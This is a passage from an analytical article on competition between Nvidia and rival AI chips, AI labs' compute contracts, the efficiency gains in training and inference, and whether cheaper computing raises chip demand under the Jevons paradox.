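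Nvidia answered the Qwen3.5 result with a new 4-bit entry for the GB300. Shan and colleagues calculate that this entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than TPUv7 in 8-bit over most of the range, but elsewhere in the same article they claim only parity. Parity is the safer reading, and it would still favour Google slightly, since 8-bit answers should be more accurate. Shan and colleagues expect that Nvidia could regain a small lead in 4-bit with enough tuning, but not in 8-bit on some models.

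SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these results because it sells research on chip shipments and the cost of owning chips, which its articles advertise. It also predicted in 2025 that Google would become a serious seller of chips, so good TPU results make its forecasts look better. Anyone can inspect the benchmark's code and measured speeds, but the full breakdown behind the hourly cost estimates is in a paid product. Because TPUv7's lead comes largely from its price, an error in those estimates could remove it. If a TPU cost an outside buyer $1.50 an hour instead of $1.21, the B200 would be slightly cheaper at 100 tokens a second per user.

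The choice of models may also favour TPUs. Google's engineers and their partners spent hundreds of hours on Qwen3.5 and related models. Ibarra and colleagues point out that it makes sense for a chipmaker to start with models whose matrix shapes suit its hardware. A model like gpt-oss, with rows of 64, would be a harder test. Another research firm, Artificial Analysis, has opened a similar benchmark, *AA-AgentPerf*, for submissions. It measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt, so it could provide a check on SemiAnalysis that doesn't depend on estimates of chip prices.

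These tests compared TPUv7 with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Rubin will follow. Google's counterpart to Rubin for inference is TPU 8i, and Google Cloud advertises that it delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation. Both companies will have to write new kernels before buyers can compare Rubin with TPU 8i.

### What Anthropic has signed

The best evidence that large buyers accept other chips comes from Anthropic, which disclosed its computing contracts when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to an amended filing on 2 November, it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If Anthropic uses less, it has to pay the difference. It has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated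 $125 billion to $150 billion. The filing's table of obligations excludes this sum because it depends on deliveries and prices.

Some of the money for Google may not go on TPUs, since Google's cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs. But Anthropic clearly depends heavily on its suppliers' own chips. Its agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to InterCapital.

Anthropic is also spending heavily on Nvidia chips. It agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based capacity through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month ($37 billion a year) once all of it is running. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon average about $27.5 billion a year over the terms of those deals. So far, Anthropic has used TPUs and Trainium alongside Nvidia chips rather than as replacements.

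The contracts make this easy to reverse. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that from early 2027 either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can't leave Google or Amazon unless they seriously breach their contracts. If Anthropic had more capacity than it needed, the SpaceX agreements would be the obvious ones to cut. Anthropic's $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft gives Nvidia some protection, since the companies announced it in 2025 as a deal for Nvidia-based computing.

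Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs. The software took "years of significant investment to build", according to the company's filing, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Few companies could afford that investment, but Anthropic can now move work to whichever chips are cheapest that month.

### OpenAI, Oracle and chips designed in-house

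OpenAI's move to TPUs is less certain. In June 2025 it said it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them on a large scale. In October 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the company intended to buy them. The terms were not final, and OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated that OpenAI had obtained about 30% off the cost of its Nvidia chips before it deployed any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. If that is right, a rival chip can reduce Nvidia's profits without reducing the number of chips it sells.

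Oracle has announced that it will start deploying TPUs in its cloud in 2027. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* that Oracle also plans to offer chips from the startup Cerebras and OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI developed Jalapeño with Broadcom and planned to start using it in late 2026. OpenAI says the chip can run some open models 1.5 times as fast as competing chips.

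Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 inference chip in January 2026. Meta has used its MTIA chips mainly to choose which posts and adverts people see, and plans to use later versions for generative AI. Neither company sells its chips, so outsiders have few measurements of their performance.

| Buyer and chips | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on Nvidia purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Google and Amazon capacity | Signed, with minimum payments | Added so far; could replace the SpaceX capacity from 2027 |
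| Anthropic: more TPUs, 2028 to 2031 | Signed, amount not fixed | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI: TPUs | Reported, terms not final | Mostly added, since OpenAI is short of computing |
| OpenAI: Jalapeño | Planned for late 2026 | Could replace some GPUs in inference |
| Oracle: TPUs | Announced for 2027 | Added to the Nvidia GPUs Oracle already rents out |
| Amazon: Trainium | In use | Replaces some GPUs, mostly for Anthropic |
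| Microsoft and Meta: own chips | In use | Replace some GPUs for internal work |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody can observe what these companies would have bought otherwise. Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so rival chips have not yet reduced them. During a shortage, a company that buys TPUs leaves more Nvidia GPUs for the next customer. But TPUs need the same scarce factory capacity and memory as Nvidia's GPUs. A large, reliable order from Anthropic helps Broadcom and Google reserve more of both, which could limit how many GPUs Nvidia can make.

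### China's forced switch

Chinese companies had little choice about leaving Nvidia. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the best American AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a slower version of the H100 for Chinese customers, which the US government barred in October 2023. Nvidia then offered a still weaker chip, the H20, until the government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, but by then the Chinese government was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

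Huawei had been preparing for longer, because the United States restricted its access to American technology in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC's factories in 2020. Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend, and its counterpart to CUDA is CANN, a set of compilers, libraries and drivers. Programmers long complained that CANN was hard to use. In 2025 Huawei said it would publish CANN's source code so that others could help improve it.

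DeepSeek has done much of that work. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that Huawei lacked a leading AI laboratory to prove that its chips worked, while DeepSeek had leading models but couldn't buy enough computing. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main kernel libraries. In October it published DeepInfer, its serving software, which runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

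On 1 December DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to the public on Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures from live traffic on the Ascend 950DT. With an average input of 98,440 tokens, half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each stream of text ran at 138 tokens a second. 97.2% of the input was already in memory from earlier requests. Each chip could process about 26,000 new input tokens a second, or 930,000 counting those already stored.

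These speeds are good enough for coding agents, but they don't show that Ascend is cheap. DeepSeek published its estimated revenue per chip, about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, but not its costs, and nobody has run the same model on Nvidia chips under the same conditions. A company with no alternative may use a chip even if it costs twice as much per token, so adoption in China is weaker evidence of value for money than Anthropic's contracts are. That adoption does show that a determined laboratory can replace CUDA for a large inference service.

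Training has been harder to move away from Nvidia. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia for training, while using Ascend for inference. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

Production capacity limits how much business other companies can take from Nvidia. Export controls restrict China's purchases of high-bandwidth memory and keep out the most advanced chipmaking machines, so Huawei's chips come from less advanced factories. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's total output of AI computing power in 2026 is about 4% of Nvidia's. Better software lets Chinese companies get more from Huawei's chips, but Huawei can't yet make enough of them to take much of Nvidia's business outside China.

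### Buyers still tied to Nvidia

Small buyers have the least to gain from the new competition. A firm that plans to spend $40 million on Nvidia chips would save about $7.2 million if TPUs were 18% cheaper for the same work. That saving would cover the cost of switching if coding agents had cut that cost to $2 million or $5.6 million, but not if testing kept it at $9.6 million. Most small buyers also rent their chips, and they can get Nvidia GPUs from dozens of companies but TPUs from very few.

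vLLM and SGLang developers concentrate on making new models run on Nvidia GPUs on the day of release. Support for AMD chips is passable, and there is little so far for TPUs. A researcher who invents an unusual kind of layer can usually get a tolerable first version running on a GPU. On a TPU, a layer whose shape leaves most of the grid idle may need a new kernel before the idea is worth testing.

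The smaller cloud companies that rent out chips also depend on their lenders, who want to know that someone else will rent the chips if the first tenant leaves. Nvidia GPUs have many possible tenants, but TPUs have no established rental market, so Google has been arranging finance itself, including a joint venture with an investment firm to lease out TPUs, according to The Information. The smaller cloud companies will probably stay with Nvidia until more of their customers can use other chips.

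Training ties some laboratories to Nvidia but not the largest ones. Google trains its models on TPUs, and Anthropic used its first big TPU order mainly for training. Rivals can reach a larger market if their chips are used for research and training as well as for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. A laboratory with fewer engineers would find it harder to move its research and training to rival chips, because a failed run on unfamiliar hardware would set it back more.

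## How much computing efficiency advances save

A company can also cut its computing bill without changing chips if researchers find a model design or training method that needs less computing on any chip. Algorithmic progress is the reduction in computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a laboratory needed 900 units of computing to reach a given score last year and needs 300 this year, progress was threefold.

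### Estimating progress in training

Most estimates measure performance by pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Loss *L* falls fairly predictably as the computing used in training, *C*, increases:

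*L* = *E* + *k* × (*g* × *C*)^(−*a*)

Here *E* is a floor that no model can get below, and researchers estimate the constants *k* and *a* from many training runs. The efficiency of the training method is *g*, which equals 1 for the old method. A new method with a *g* of 3 does as well as the old one would with three times the computing.

Small differences in loss produce large differences in *g*. Suppose a new method uses the same amount of computing and lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 5.3%. The gain is about threefold if *a* is 0.05, 3.9-fold if *a* is 0.04, and 2.5-fold if *a* is 0.06.

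The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2024 fitted curves of this kind to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

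Hans Gundlach and colleagues then tried to trace the gain to particular inventions, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to be 22,000-fold. The inventions they tested, by removing them one at a time from small models, accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others in the research literature added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. A transformer's prediction error falls faster as computing grows, so its advantage goes from small to very large as training runs get bigger. With this effect included, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

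So the rate of progress varies between developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many inventions help little at small scale, or even do harm. Small models seem to have improved more slowly than threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

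The programmer Andrej Karpathy got a similar result for a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes training costs of about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips got cheaper, so better methods and data contributed less than 2.5-fold.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that loss across 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the formula above, steady growth in computing should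 bring smaller and smaller falls, so it would not explain the acceleration.

Better algorithms may explain part of the fall in loss, but loss also falls when a laboratory trains with more computing, so nobody can calculate an efficiency gain from these figures without knowing how much computing went into each model. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited all at once from two years of research and a backlog of computing. The older figures fit this account, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz also mentions that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort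 comparisons with its oldest models.

If gw is right, part of the steep fall comes from catching up and will not last, so the average over the whole period would be a better guide to future savings than the rate since February.

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) makes this point alongside Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The omission matters a good deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. However, some of that improvement came from more computing per question, because o3 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

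### Savings when the model runs

Engineers can measure inference savings more directly by running the same job with and without a given method. The methods below work on any maker's chips, unlike the most finely tuned attention kernels and number formats.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks the few sub-networks that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, counts this as an 18-fold reduction in computing. That figure is generous, because a model that used all 671 billion weights would probably give better answers. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a fairer comparison, since it uses all its weights for every token and DeepSeek-V3 performs at least as well. The reduction relative to Llama is 11-fold.

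The operator still needs enough memory for all 671 billion of DeepSeek's weights. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that every token shares. If 100 tokens in a batch were routed to experts at random, they would use about 96% of the 256, and the chip would have to read nearly all the weights. On a busy server, using only some experts per token therefore saves much more arithmetic than memory traffic.

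Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 15 billion weights. R1 needs about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token as the small model and about 45 times as much memory for its weights. In DeepSeek's tests, the small model scored 69.7% on a mathematics contest and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. R1 scored 79.8% and 71.5%. Distillation therefore saves a company money only on tasks where the small model's lower accuracy is good enough.

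The key-value cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a conversation, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. Shrinking the cache saves money mainly because each chip can serve more users at once. Each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which compare tokens in different ways, but groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values. This cuts the cache from 2.6 megabytes per token to 0.33, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 33 gigabytes instead of 262. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed row of numbers from which it can rebuild the keys and values, and DeepSeek measured a cache 93.3% smaller than that of its previous large model. Other methods, such as Google's TurboQuant, store the cached numbers in fewer bits.

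In speculative decoding, one pass through a large model's weights checks all the tokens that a small model has guessed. If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the small one makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens from each pass is

(1 − α^(*k*+1)) / (1 − α).

In speculative decoding, if a small model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias of Google measured speedups of two to three times in 2023, with no change in the large model's output. Running the small model takes time, which offsets some of the theoretical gain.

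Batching saved much less in early serving software, which held a batch together until the longest answer ended. If three answers had 100 tokens and a fourth had 700, the server kept four places open for 700 steps but used only 36% of that capacity. Orca, a system that researchers in South Korea published in 2022, gives a place to a new request as soon as an answer ends. Its developers measured up to 36.9 times the throughput of Nvidia's FasterTransformer software at the same response time. The Berkeley developers of vLLM then found that existing systems wasted 60% to 80% of the memory they set aside for the cache. By dividing the cache into small pages, they raised throughput by another factor of two to four.

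Prompt caching keeps the key-value cache after a request ends so that it can be reused if the next request starts with the same text, as requests from coding agents usually do. DeepSeek reported 97.2% reuse for V4.1 Flash, which means the chips have to process only about one input token in 36. Caching does not help a customer who asks a single short question.

The combined saving is smaller than the product of these factors. Speculative decoding and batching both use arithmetic circuits that would otherwise sit idle while data arrives from memory, so speculative decoding helps much less once the batches are full. Prompt caching uses memory that could hold another user's conversation. An operator that already uses good serving software can't get the 36.9-fold gain from it again.

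### The price of a fixed score

The prices customers pay reflect all these efficiency advances, along with cheaper chips and changes in sellers' margins. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the combined effect using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score on each benchmark, they found the cheapest way to reach it at different dates over the past three years. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, it falls to about 8% of its original level in a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold drop.

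Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles. At the end of January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This fall was much steeper than the average because costs drop fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later.

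The price of an answer has four parts:

price = tokens × computing per token × cost of a unit of computing × (price ÷ cost).

Smaller models and better designs reduce the computing needed per token. Cheaper chips lower the cost of a unit of computing, and so does software that keeps the chips busier. Competition reduces the seller's markup.

Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos of Epoch AI found in 2023 that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs had doubled every 2.1 years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing the 13-fold total by 1.4 leaves about 9.3-fold for everything else. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of a fixed score fell six times as fast as the cost of computing. If that is a ratio of percentage rates, it implies a 1.5-fold gain from computing and leaves about 8.5-fold for everything else.

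Both figures may understate the contribution of chips, because inference depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so agentic capacity per unit of raw computing grew about 1.8-fold. If raw computing per dollar also grew 1.4-fold, chips would have contributed about 2.5-fold, leaving roughly 5-fold for everything else.

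Gundlach and colleagues also tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms to falling prices, in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To limit the effect of sellers' margins, they looked only at open models, which any company can download and serve in competition with others. After they removed the fall in hardware prices, about threefold a year remained. Combining that threefold with the 1.4-fold gain from chips gives a rough split of each estimate:

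| Price estimate | Total fall per year | Chips and algorithms | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10-fold | 4.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, just after a score is first reached | 75-fold | 4.2-fold | 18-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

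Chips and algorithms can explain nearly all of the later fall but only a little of the early one. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. In Du's example, OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and DeepSeek launched its own reasoning model at $0.55, a 27-fold difference that Du attributes to market power. But DeepSeek's model may also have been much cheaper to run. Smaller models often follow a large one within months, so some of the early fall is probably a real saving in computing.

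Margins can't fall forever. A seller that charges five times its costs can cut its price fivefold before it starts to lose money. Some sellers have cut further. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that AI companies make large losses, so their investors have paid for part of the fall in prices.

A chipmaker's sales depend on how much computing is saved. If competition halves the markup on an answer, the answer becomes cheaper but takes just as much chip time. The threefold estimate is therefore a better guide than the 13-fold one to how many chips a fixed amount of work requires.

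### Why bills fall less than prices

Few customers keep buying the same performance for years. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of performance, not an average of what people pay. Du's list prices show a much slower decline. Prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, or fell 1.9-fold a year, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du sorted models into classes by price, so any flagship that became cheap dropped out of the flagship class, which makes flagship prices look steadier than they were. The trend lines also fit the data poorly. Still, a customer who always wants the best model has saved far less than 13-fold a year.

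Models also use more tokens for each task. In April 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the length of answers to benchmark questions was growing fivefold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold for other models. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and groups of agents about 15 times as many.

By 2026 a single request from a coding agent could be longer than a novel. The median AgentX request had 142,016 input tokens, and a session contains many requests. Suppose an agent's first request has 2,000 tokens and each later one has 2,000 more. The 70th request has 140,000 tokens, but the whole session sends about 5 million. With prompt caching, the chip doesn't have to process most of them again, but it must still read the stored keys and values each time it generates a new token.

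If a company pays $1 for a task today, its bill a year later depends far more on what it chooses to run than on the 13-fold fall.

| Choice a year later | Price per token | Tokens per task | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model with today's performance | One-thirteenth | Same | $0.08 |
| Newest model, at today's price per token | Same | Same | $1 |
| Newest model, working as an agent | Same | Four times as many | $4 |

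The company pays the $4 because it gets better work for it, but a forecast of its computing use based on the first row would be wrong by a factor of about 50.

### Wider access and better frontier models

Some efficiency gains mainly let more firms match what the leaders achieved earlier. Distillation is the clearest case, because a small model trained on a large one's answers rarely overtakes it. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier, so a firm satisfied with last year's performance may not need a data-centre chip.

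Other gains also improve the best models. A laboratory that finds a threefold saving in training can keep its budget and train as if it had three times the chips, provided the saving holds up in the largest training runs. Epoch AI expects the savings from several features of DeepSeek-V3 to do so, including its compressed key-value cache and its method of balancing work between experts. If a method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, the laboratories with the most computing power gain the most from it. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger.

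According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models since they appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. These gains come partly from using more tokens, which cheaper inference makes more affordable. Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of training these models, because they write huge numbers of practice answers during reinforcement learning, and methods such as speculative decoding and better batching reduce the computing each answer needs.

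## When greater efficiency raises chip purchases, and who keeps the gain

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country would run out of cheap coal. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines could increase coal use. A better engine makes power cheaper, so factory owners find more uses for it, and the extra engines can burn more coal than the improvement saves. Jevons was answering optimists who expected improved engines to reduce the coal factories needed. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) quotes him as writing that "the very contrary is the truth" about the belief that economical use of fuel reduces consumption. He held this only "as a rule", according to Knowledge Problem's *Efficiency, Conservation, and the Inescapable Jevons Paradox*.

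Economists now call this result the Jevons paradox. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* calls the name misleading, because the argument is counterintuitive but not contradictory. The paradox is the bolder of two claims Jevons made, that extra use can more than offset the saving. His more modest claim was that extra use offsets part of it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI on 27 January 2025. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, which seemed to have cost very little to train. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% because investors thought AI companies would need fewer GPUs. Nadella posted that "as AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket". Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, so he had good reason to want investors to believe it. His prediction was also about the use of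 AI, which can rise sharply while chip purchases fall. If people use twice as much AI and each chip does four times as much work, the world needs half as many chips.

### Rebound in energy markets

Economists measure the effect as a rebound:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving).

If a new air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year but saves only 9 because its owner runs it more, the rebound is 10%. The Jevons paradox requires a rebound of more than 100%, which economists call backfire.

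Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, reviewed the more reliable studies of driving and household electricity, which implied a direct rebound of 5% to 40%, mostly 5% to 25%. People with more economical cars drive a little more, but rarely enough to cancel the fuel saving.

Direct rebound leaves out effects on the rest of the economy, such as how people spend the money they save. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire even with these included, though they described knowledge of the effects on growth as limited. Stern (2020) was less sure. In *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, he cites some recent studies of whole economies that put the rebound at around 100%. He also describes research showing that developing countries use about as much energy as rich countries did at the same level of income, even though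 many of their products are more efficient than those the rich countries used then. This is partly because people buy more energy-intensive goods.

The type of technology may matter too. In its discussion of backfire, UKERC (2007), an assessment from the UK Energy Research Centre, singles out "pervasive" technologies, which many industries use. AI chips are arguably more like the steam engine than a household air conditioner, because firms are still finding new uses for them.

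But efficiency gains in computing have not always backfired. Between 2010 and 2018, data-centre computation grew by 550% while electricity use grew by only about 6%, according to Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Each unit of electricity did about six times as much computing. Some of the growth in computation would have happened anyway as more people went online, so the rebound was probably large but below 100%.

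### The demand rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for chips. Let *e* be the output of one chip in an hour, such as the number of tokens it produces, and *r* the rent for that hour. If sellers charge only what the chip costs them, a token costs *r*/*e*. Let *ε* be the price elasticity of demand for tokens and *A* the size of the market. Users then buy

tokens = *A* × (*r*/*e*)^(−*ε*).

Dividing by *e*, the tokens each chip makes in an hour, gives the number of chip-hours they need:

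chip-hours = *A* × *r*^(−*ε*) × *e*^(*ε*−1).

If rents and the size of the market stay the same, demand for chips changes in proportion to *e*^(*ε*−1). The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles.

| Price elasticity | Token price | Tokens bought | Chip-hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | Half | 2 times | Same |
| 1.5 | Half | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

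Doubling efficiency halves the chip time needed for each token, so users have to buy twice as many tokens to keep the same number of chips busy, which they do when the elasticity is exactly 1. If the elasticity were as low as the 0.05 to 0.40 that Gillingham and colleagues found for energy, doubling efficiency would cut chip demand to between 52% and 66% of its old level.

An elasticity above 1 does not guarantee rapid growth. At 1.1, a threefold gain in efficiency raises chip demand by only about 12% (3^0.1). If cheaper chips also cut the cost of a unit of computing 1.4-fold in a year, total demand for computing would grow about 1.6-fold. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so other factors would have to account for the rest. A threefold efficiency gain would produce 2.5-fold growth by itself only if the elasticity were about 1.8.

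The elasticity depends on how many possible uses are slightly too expensive at today's price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how lower costs make more tasks worth running. Suppose a company has a million documents, and an AI summary of each is worth 60 cents. It buys none at $1 and a million at 50 cents. If efficiency gains halve the price again to 25 cents, the company has no more documents to summarise, so its use of chips halves.

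Elasticity can change as prices fall. Hull and Sattath (2026) point out in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* that it isn't constant along a straight-line demand curve. On such a curve, if the elasticity is 1.5 at today's price, a 1.2-fold efficiency gain raises chip demand by 4%, a 1.5-fold gain leaves it unchanged, and a twofold gain cuts it by 12.5%. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, the twofold gain would raise demand by 41%. An elasticity measured from small price changes may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a thirteenfold fall in price.

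### Gains that don't reach the buyer's bill

Users respond to the price they pay, which falls by less than the efficiency gain allows if sellers keep part of that gain. Let *φ* be the share sellers pass on, defined so that the token price changes in proportion to *e*^(−*φ*). Chip demand then changes in proportion to *e*^(*φε*−1) and rises only if the elasticity *ε* is above 1/*φ*.

If sellers pass on 60%, the threshold elasticity is 1.67. Doubled efficiency then cuts the token price by 34% instead of 50%. At an elasticity of 1.5, chip demand falls by 7%, whereas with full pass-through it would rise by 41%. High profits at AI companies can therefore reduce demand for chips, because each token needs less chip time but the price hasn't fallen enough for users to buy the extra tokens that would offset this.

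The AI may also be a small part of what a task costs. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that when firms use models to evaluate work, a cheap model call doesn't make the evaluation cheap if people must still review the result. Suppose a contract check costs $2 for the AI and $8 for a lawyer's time. If the AI's cost halves, the cost of the whole check falls by only 10%, to $9. Even if demand for checks has an elasticity of 1.5, the firm orders just 17% more of them, and its use of chips falls by 41%. If the lawyer's time costs little because the AI rarely makes mistakes, the same fall in AI prices raises demand for checks much more.

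Modellers have made opposite assumptions about how strongly demand for AI computing responds to price. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses price elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing is a small part of the value of AI services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts an elasticity above 1 because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. Neither figure is a measurement of AI demand, and estimates for ordinary cloud computing vary, with some above 1 and some below.

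### When chips are scarce

So far the rent has stayed the same, as it would if chipmakers could supply any number of chips at the going price. During a shortage the number of chip-hours is fixed, so the rent has to change instead. Holding chip-hours constant in the demand formula gives

*r* proportional to *e*^((*ε*−1)/*ε*).

When efficiency doubles, the same chips produce twice as many tokens, and the token price has to fall until people buy them all.

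| Price elasticity | Tokens sold | Token price | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.25 times | 0.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.5 times | Same |
| 1.5 | 2 times | 0.63 times | 1.26 times |

If each chip produces twice as many tokens, sellers have to cut the token price to sell them all. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 37% cut is enough, so each chip earns 26% more and its owner can charge a higher rent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by 75%, which halves each chip's revenue. In a shortage, a rebound would therefore raise rents first, and chip sales would follow as factories expanded.

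Actual supply is between fixed and unlimited. Suppose a 1% rise in rents increases the supply of chips by 1%. Doubling efficiency would then raise both rents and chip use by 15% if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and lower both by 21% if it is 0.5. The threshold between a rise and a fall is still 1. Gillingham and colleagues found similarly that when efficiency reduces energy use, a fall in the price of energy can make the reduction smaller but cannot by itself turn it into an increase.

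Nvidia has bet heavily on rising demand. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Larger commitments let it sell more chips if an efficiency gain increases demand. If demand is inelastic, Nvidia would still have to pay for the components while its chip prices fell.

### Better models and larger training runs

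The demand rule treats an efficiency gain as a lower price for the same product. AI companies often use the gain to make a better product instead, which raises *A*, the size of the market.

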